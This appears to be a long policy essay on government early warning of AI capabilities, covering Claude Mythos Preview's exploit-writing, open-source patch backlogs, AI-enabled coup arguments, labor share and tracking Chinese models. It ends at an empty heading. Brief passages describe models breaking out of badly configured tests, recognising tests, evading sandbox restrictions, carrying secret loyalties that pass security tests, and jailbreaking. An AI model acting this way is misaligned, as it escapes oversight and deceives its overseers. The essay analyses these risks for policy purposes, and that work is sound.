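The best real test of early warning is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than the company's previous models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe asking Anthropic's models to write exploits, or working attacks, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits.

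The model could also find flaws that nobody knew about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic found it in a thousand-run search that cost under $20,000. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking, so a list of the company's training goals would not have revealed it.

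In February, Anthropic started using an early version of its Mythos model to search open-source software for flaws, according to the May text of its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Between then and April 7, when it announced the model, it briefed senior American officials on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release", as heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reported. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

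It is unclear how many days' notice officials got. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announcement says many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so officials may have known by March. A rule requiring notice when the February search began would have informed them 38 to 65 days before the announcement. Only part of that time would have been extra notice, because Anthropic briefed them early anyway. The rule would have added more notice with a developer that preferred to stay silent.

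Anthropic gave access to the model only to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to repair their systems before similar models spread, and OpenAI was already finishing one, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

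The government was slow to use its head start. Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, by mid-April. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA could not use the model, although some other agencies could. CISA got access at least a month and a half after the launch, about a week before a June report by Defense One (2026). By then, the White House had still not set clear rules for using the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes how the administration was trying at the time to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk while negotiating to use its model.

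News also reached the states slowly. California's cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC) issued its bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), three weeks after the launch, and the bulletin gave the wrong launch date.

By June, about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries had joined Anthropic's program, including some in power, water and health care, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. On June 2 the president signed an order that set up voluntary early access for the government and a clearinghouse for software flaws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Later that month the government restricted the release of Anthropic's newer models.

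Defenders had about four months before a model that anyone could download came close to Mythos Preview. On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 percent. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, so they could have come out no earlier than 143 days after Anthropic's April 7 announcement. That would have been enough time for the 120-day repairs in the example if defenders had known on April 7 what to repair, but they didn't yet know about most of the flaws because Mythos Preview kept finding more.

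### Whether warning helps when repairs are slow

One objection is that early warning does little for people who already know about more flaws than they can fix. Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, is a good test of this objection. The company published counts on its disclosure dashboard in May and November (Anthropic, 2026).

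| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if no more arrived. They could patch about 100 flaws in an extra 30 days, or 2 percent of the backlog.

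Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Security firms hired by Anthropic check many findings before the company reports them, and by November they had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the main problem is the backlog. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

Other counts also show a large backlog. Anthropic's separate ledger of individual flaws marks only 217 as fixed, according to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger listed 202. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that people reviewed it too little.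 In a separate effort by the security firm Trail of Bits, projects had accepted fixes for 466 of 2,036 reported bugs, or 23 percent.

But a long queue matters less if much of it is harmless. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severely. Security contractors had agreed much more closely with Claude in April, giving exactly the same rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they may be better placed to judge which flaws attackers can reach. If they fix the dangerous flaws first, 100 extra patches could be worth far more than 2 percent of the total benefit.

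Companies that own their code can also repair it much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

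So the objection is strong for volunteer-run software and much weaker for large software companies. Governments could use the warning to pay for more reviewers and maintainers on volunteer projects before the reports arrive. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security on August 21, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026). That was more than four months after it announced the model.

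Defenders also have less time to keep a flaw secret. From January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, because other people's models increasingly find the same ones. VulnCheck's figures fit this explanation, since the number of duplicates marked in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

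Publishing a patch can endanger people who don't install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can study a patch to work out the flaw it fixes, then target machines that still have that flaw. The 120 days in the example therefore have to include time to install the patch. A government that pushes developers to publish patches sooner without helping hospitals install them could leave the hospitals worse off.

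So far, attacks have risen less than the number of newly discovered flaws might suggest. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the public catalog of software flaws had grown by more than 100,000 entries in the year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. In an August interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said the number of flaws attackers used was not growing from year to year. Clubic later reported that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent of flaws, which would mean the number had grown along with the total.

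Attackers had used two of the 442 cataloged flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Researchers could also find many of the same flaws without Mythos, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But attacks would also be rare if restricted access and early repairs had worked, so the count doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated. It also covers only flaws that defenders found and made public.

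### The HAWK signature scheme

Warning is most valuable while a flaw is still easy to fix. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, which was still a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours of model work, for about $100,000.

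The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No one had deployed it, so no one had to replace any equipment.

If HAWK had already been in use in cars, payment cards and government networks, replacing it could have taken years, and a month's notice would have made little difference. A hostile state that found the attack first could have kept it secret and waited for others to adopt HAWK. If officials know that models can now find such attacks, they can have models attack a proposed standard before approving it.

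### Harm that is hard to reverse

Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release, whereas a hospital can often restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack. Evaluations of AI's biological skills have been worrying but inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It was also unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work would still hold novices back.

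A month's notice is far too short to develop a vaccine. The fast Covid-19 effort took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorization in Britain, and researchers couldn't learn from a report about an AI model which pathogen to prepare for. Officials could use the month to keep versions of the model without safeguards out of public hands, ask companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders more strictly, and stock protective equipment. They would sometimes do this for a model that turned out to be harmless, but a fair number of false alarms could be acceptable when the possible damage is this severe and lasting.

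Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's control and people can't easily stop it, could leave no warning time. The danger would begin with internal use, so a notice tied to the release date could come too late. METR's low estimate of the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models is only partly reassuring, given the break-ins during badly configured tests and models' growing ability to recognize a test. To give officials time to act, developers would have to report weaker warning signs, such as a model getting around restrictions in a sealed test environment, before giving a more capable successor access to their own systems.

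## Who gains and who holds power when capabilities are hidden

Advance warning of new AI capabilities protects people from criminals and hostile states, but the owner of a hidden capability can also exploit it. If only the company knows what its best model can do, it might use that knowledge to gain political power. Customers it gives early access might gain an advantage over everyone else, and workers might lose income before any government knows to expect it. People often treat these worries about power, access and income as one, although the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

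### The argument about seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. The argument concerns systems more broadly capable than people, not the models of 2026.

1. Anyone who seizes a country needs help from soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do those people's work, so a plotter would no longer need their consent.
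3. A few people will control the most capable systems.
4. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead of the rest.
5. Outsiders who don't know about the lead can't limit it or prepare for it.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or military leader replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone inside an AI company builds a secret loyalty into its models, which pass every security test and later act for that person.
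- A few executives or officials keep superhuman skills in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to themselves.

History supports the claim that plotters need help. The August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

It is much harder to show that AI could replace those troops. The best public models still fall short on ordinary office tasks at Epoch AI. Holding a country also takes physical force, and AI can supply that only if somebody builds and deploys large numbers of armed machines, which people would probably notice. A plotter might need fewer machines if superhuman hacking could disable the other side's equipment, but this is speculative because nobody has built such systems.

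No developer seems far enough ahead now, either. Even open-weight models are only about four months behind. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, credited competition among AI companies with keeping access relatively broad. But the lead could grow. If progress runs at twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month lead contains as much progress as an eight-month lead used to.

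A model might also refuse to help with a coup, but an insider could get around that by using one of the developer's helpful-only versions or by training the refusals away. That insider would be taking a serious personal risk, because ruling through AI means giving it a great deal of power while few people check what it does. This would make it easier for a system with its own goals to take power from the insider.

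Milestone reports would help mainly with exclusive access. If a developer has to tell somebody outside the company that its model has superhuman hacking skills, a few executives can't quietly keep those skills to themselves. Reports would do little about secret loyalties, because they cover what a model can do and not whom it serves. Finding a hidden loyalty takes an audit of the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Reports would also do little to stop a government from openly replacing its soldiers with obedient machines, under contracts that the legislature had approved.

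Nobody can put a well-founded probability on any of this. The case for reporting holds even if the probability is low, since developers already run most of the relevant tests and reporting the results takes little extra work. Disclosure alone doesn't reduce the advantage that developers hold, however. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to disclose how they use their computing power and to give several independent groups access to their strongest systems.

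### Who gets a strong model first

Someone has to decide who uses a powerful model first, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview and the American government did for GPT-5.6. Starting with large software companies made sense for security, because their fixes protect everyone who uses their products. Giving the model to one very large bank while a regional bank waits is harder to justify. Even after expanding, Anthropic's program left out most of the world, including many hospitals and power companies that run the same software.

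A rough calculation shows how much a head start could be worth. Suppose a firm gets a new model four months before its competitors, and all its work becomes 1.8 times as fast, the speedup METR's pilot found for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. In those four months, the firm does work that would take its competitors 7.2 months, which puts it 3.2 months ahead. The lead stops growing once the competitors get the model, but if the firm gets every new model early, it gains another 3.2 months each time. Repeated early access is therefore much more valuable than a single early look, though few firms would see such a large speedup across all their work.

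Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, describes a scenario in which firms with less access to improving AI have slower productivity growth and fall steadily further behind better-supplied firms. Barr does not predict this outcome, but notes that AI's ability to speed up its own development seems to be concentrating the market further.

Broad access might do the reverse. Barr cites an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent and improved quality by 18 percent. The people who had done worst without AI improved most. If that holds for businesses too, small and inexperienced firms would lose the most from a long wait for access.

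Secrecy explains only part of unequal access. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. Anyone can use a public chatbot, so a reporting law would not narrow that gap.

A report on an unreleased model doesn't give anyone access to it, but it lets officials ask who has access and why. Officials might then choose favorites of their own to receive access. A government could guard against this by publishing the criteria for early access and, where security allows, the list of recipients. Officials could also profit from what they read, for instance by selling shares in a company whose main product a new model can replace. The STOCK Act of 2012 already bars members of Congress and federal officials from trading on nonpublic information they learn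 through their work.

### How much AI has changed workers' share of income

The labor share is the part of economic output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the United States it reached a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) instead measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show a fall between quarters. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, because profits have been growing considerably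 faster than pay.

Most of the decline in the US labor share of national income came too early for AI to explain it. The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), a report on a November speech by Barr. It has since fallen to 52.8 percent, 7.2 points below the bottom of that range. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June 2026, put the share a year earlier at 55.3 percent. So at least 4.7 of the 7.2 points, about two-thirds, were lost before the much stronger models of 2026 existed.

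The past year is harder to judge, because the share fell steeply just as more companies adopted AI. AI may well have contributed, but nobody has shown by how much. Scheid credits it with at least part of the decline. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the split between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom. Inflation driven by oil prices also wiped out that quarter's rise in pay. Barr lists three explanations from the research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competing companies, and weaker bargaining power. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital also account for some of the fall. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much each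 of these matters.

The effect on jobs also looks small so far. In July, Barr saw "little evidence of economy-wide job displacement", though some research suggested that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that in November Barr still saw relatively little displacement but urged preparation for "serious short-term disruptions". If the changes come quickly, workers will find it hard to adjust.

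In an economy of about $33 trillion, one percentage point of national income is about $330 billion a year. American payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and part of Medicare, take about 15.3 percent of most wages. If one point of national income moved from pay to profits, those programs could lose up to about $50 billion a year. Higher taxes on profits might replace some of that money, but the government would have to redirect it to the programs.

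Milestone reports would be less useful for dealing with job losses than for dealing with hacking. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, whereas an employer has to buy it, fit it into the business and decide what to do about the staff. If the model is public, governments can watch most of this happen. A few months' extra notice is also too short to retrain a workforce, although it would help an unemployment office decide how many people to hire. Early notice matters more if a developer keeps a model to itself and uses it to compete directly with other companies, because there would be no product launch to warn those companies' workers.

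### Making employers report AI's effects on jobs

In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under the bill, large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs related to AI, and the department would publish a report on them, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, adds that the reports would be quarterly and would also cover positions left unfilled because of AI, as well as any hiring and retraining that AI brings about. *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, 2026) announced a House version with the same name in June 2026.

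Counting unfilled positions is sensible. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer service workers and a fifth of them leave each year. If the company stops replacing those who leave because AI handles the calls, 200 jobs disappear in the first year, and a count of layoffs alone would not include them.

The main difficulty is deciding which job losses are due to AI. A manager who cuts staff during a slump may blame AI to make the company look modern, while one who has replaced people with AI may avoid bad publicity by giving another reason. The count would also miss jobs lost at a company whose customers leave for a rival with better AI, because that company could honestly blame weak sales. A start-up that runs on AI from the beginning would have no layoffs to report.

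Capability tracking could make these figures more informative. If the government knows when models first became able to process routine insurance claims, economists can compare hiring for that job with hiring for similar work before and after that date. They would have to allow for slow adoption, and other changes could still distort the comparison. But a dated measurement of what models can do would be stronger evidence than a manager's opinion about why a job disappeared. Employers' reports arrive after jobs are lost, so they are more useful for directing help to the right places than for early warning.

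### Whether secret reports would strengthen the executive

The risk of someone seizing power can also be a reason against reporting. Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the possible plotters, and a confidential report would show a head of state which company has the most useful model. A president could then demand exclusive use of that model, block its release or take over the company. Officials might also merge the leading laboratories into one national program to advance AI faster, and the laboratories would then no longer limit one another as rivals. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

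Events in 2026, including the administration's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, give this objection some weight. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under two presidential appointees, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It began work on a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

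But these events also weaken the objection, because they show that the executive can get information without a new reporting law. Anthropic's early briefings on Mythos Preview, for instance, were voluntary. When a developer cooperates, a legal duty to report might add little to what the president knows but a lot to what Congress knows. A statute could also forbid officials to use reports for partisan or commercial ends, a restriction that informal briefings don't carry.

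How much a mandatory report would affect a possible takeover depends on what the president already knows. Mythos Preview was famous within days, so a president who wanted to seize a leading laboratory had little need for a confidential report. A report makes more difference when a company has said nothing in public. Developers could limit the danger by reporting test results but not model weights or training methods, which would also reduce the harm from a leak. However, the test results alone may make the company worth taking over.

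### Sending reports to the legislature, the courts or the public

Who else receives the report may matter more than whether the executive does.

| Recipient | What it could do with a report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Test the model, warn operators, guard against theft | Could use the information for the president's own ends |
| Legislature | Question officials, change the law, withhold money | Slow, and may side with the president |
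| Courts | Strike down an unlawful order | Act only when somebody brings a case |
| Public | Apply political pressure, check for favoritism | Attackers and rival developers learn too |

A legislature is the most natural second recipient because it usually includes the president's opponents. Under American intelligence law, which offers a precedent, the president has to keep two congressional committees informed of intelligence activities but can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders. Similar limits on AI reporting could weaken oversight, because legislators who can't consult experts or speak in public have little power to object. Congress would also need people who can interpret test results. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, though the Government Accountability Office now does some similar work. Davidson and colleagues recommend building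 technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature.

Judges decide disputes, so they are badly placed to monitor a stream of reports. They are more useful when the government orders a company to withhold a model or hand it over. A company that challenged the order could cite its report, and the judge could check under seal whether the reported result justified the order. This works only if the company is willing to sue, and one that depends on government contracts may prefer not to.

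Public disclosure is the strongest protection against secret cooperation between a company and a president. The policy writer Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo have proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability. The risk of doing so depends on the capability. Workers and legislators could learn immediately that a model can draft contracts or process insurance claims, because that news endangers nobody. But if a model can break into banks, attackers would learn from the announcement what is possible, and rivals may hurry to catch up. In that case, the developer could report confidentially first and later publish the date and the general capability, without the method.

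Sending the confidential version to an executive agency and to legislators from both parties on the same day would make it harder for any one official to suppress or exploit it. More recipients also make a leak more likely, which is another reason to leave out anything that would help a reader build or steal the model.

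## How a state can track AI progress abroad

American officials can't order a Chinese company to report a new capability, so they have to work out what foreign developers can do from the models those developers release, the chips they buy, the papers they publish and whatever intelligence agencies can learn.

### Substitutes for a report

Testing released models gives the best evidence. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can run them on their own computers and try any task they like. Chinese officials testing the best American models usually have to go through the developer's own service, with its safeguards switched on. But this kind of testing can begin only when a model is released, and it misses any model that a company doesn't release.

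Chips and electricity can reveal a project earlier. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier training is hard to hide because it needs huge, visible data centers and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. Officials can look for such sites in satellite photographs and compare them with chip sales figures, although these omit smuggled chips.

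The number of chips a company has doesn't show how well it uses them. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, while xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, 120 times as much. Yet Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Kimi came out four months later, but an analyst who ranked the two by compute would have badly underrated Kimi. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for watching compute.

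Papers, job advertisements and staff moves show what a company is working on. Simple counts are less useful. China files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but that doesn't show whether any Chinese company has a better model. Companies can also leave their most valuable methods out of their papers.

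Only intelligence collection, such as intercepting messages or using a source inside a company, can reveal unreleased models and private plans. The evidence it produces is also the hardest to check. A source may pass on a rumor, and an intercepted test score means little to an analyst who doesn't know the test. Because the findings are secret, outside experts can't correct them.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

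CAISI has published the most detailed government tests of foreign models.

| Chinese models | Published | American models compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Close in mathematics and science, far behind GPT-5 in hacking contests |
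| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| Kimi K3 (hacking only, with the UK AI Security Institute) | July 23, 2026 | The best American models at hacking | Well behind, but ahead of every earlier open-weight model tested |

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

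CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1 percent to 91.8, but much lower on hacking contest tasks, 40 percent to 73.5. The mathematics result alone would have suggested that China had caught up.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by combining results from five fields into one score, using a statistical method much like Epoch's. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek scored 800. Each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

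DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private software test, but 97 to 100 on a well-known mathematics contest. Developers can tune a model to public tests or report only the ones it does well on. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more believable.

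Readers still have reasons to be careful with CAISI's work. It built the private software test itself, so outsiders can't check it, and it estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The political setting is a bigger concern. When CAISI published its first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the center, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency whose secretary says this might find it hard to publish the opposite result. However, CAISI has reported some unwelcome findings. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

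CAISI has also become much faster at publishing its reports. Its first report appeared 253 days after DeepSeek released R1. The Kimi K2 Thinking report took 36 days, and the Kimi K3 report took seven.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary programs on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

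The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results compare the models' maximum ability, not how much help a criminal could get from each product. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A weaker model that anyone can download and use to attack a hospital's network may be more dangerous to the hospital than a stronger model that refuses.

### How far behind Chinese models are

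Most estimates that give the gap between Chinese and American models in months put it at four to eight. Epoch AI found that from 2023 until late 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. DeepSeek concedes in its technical paper that V4 trails the best models by three to six months, as CFR, an American think tank, points out.

Estimates in percent make the gap between the US and China sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and said it had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about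 3 percent.

These percentages are compatible with a lag of many months, because raw scores bunch together near the top of a test. On a test of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 at 90 percent and GPT-5.5 at 96, which means DeepSeek V4 got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

Estimates also depend on which models they compare. Epoch AI's newer figure of four months compares open-weight models with closed ones, and some open-weight models are American while some Chinese models are closed. It also covers a later period than the seven-month figure, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that China has caught up by three months.

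The gap differs between skills too, even within hacking. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that on short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, but on long attacks it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. So although the next version, GLM-5.3, slightly outscored Mythos Preview on CyberGym in August, it might not match that model in a long attack.

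A single release can quickly change how models from different countries compare. In late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

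The gap may now be growing. CFR notes that American companies are using AI to speed up their own research. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). All these estimates compare models that people outside the company can use. If American companies keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than any of these estimates suggests.

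Where Chinese capabilities come from may matter more than how many months they lag behind American ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese progress if most of it comes from the United States, but would let China catch up if most of it is homegrown. It is hard to tell which is the case by testing a finished model.

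### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek's release of R1 shows how something already public can surprise a government. The company had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024. In late December it published V3, the model on which R1 was built, with a detailed technical paper. The paper put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

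R1 followed on January 20, 2025. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that good AI no longer needed so many chips. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call".

Some specialists were much less surprised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual trend. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but Epoch's later data support his point about cost. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would have fallen about 24-fold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. V3 was clearly better than GPT-4 and used about a sixth of the compute, which is well within that trend.

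The speed was more surprising. R1 came only about four months after OpenAI first released a reasoning model, o1-preview, without publishing how it worked.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only one training run, so the markets and the press were wrong to conclude at first that China had caught up for a few million dollars. That China had caught up at all was partly true for a short time. Business Today reports that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, by Stanford's measure. But on Epoch's index every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and by September CAISI found DeepSeek's newer V3.1 clearly behind.

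Watching data centers would have given no warning. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 2,000 of the chips described earlier could complete that training in under two months, and a project that small is unlikely to show up in satellite images. An official who read the V3 paper at Christmas would have had almost a month's warning at no cost.

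Much the same thing happened in July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 awed developers and alarmed Washington because it seemed to rival the best American systems. This time officials had a measurement only a week later, when the joint British and American test showed that the model did not rival those systems, at least in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak result.

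### Who does the tracking

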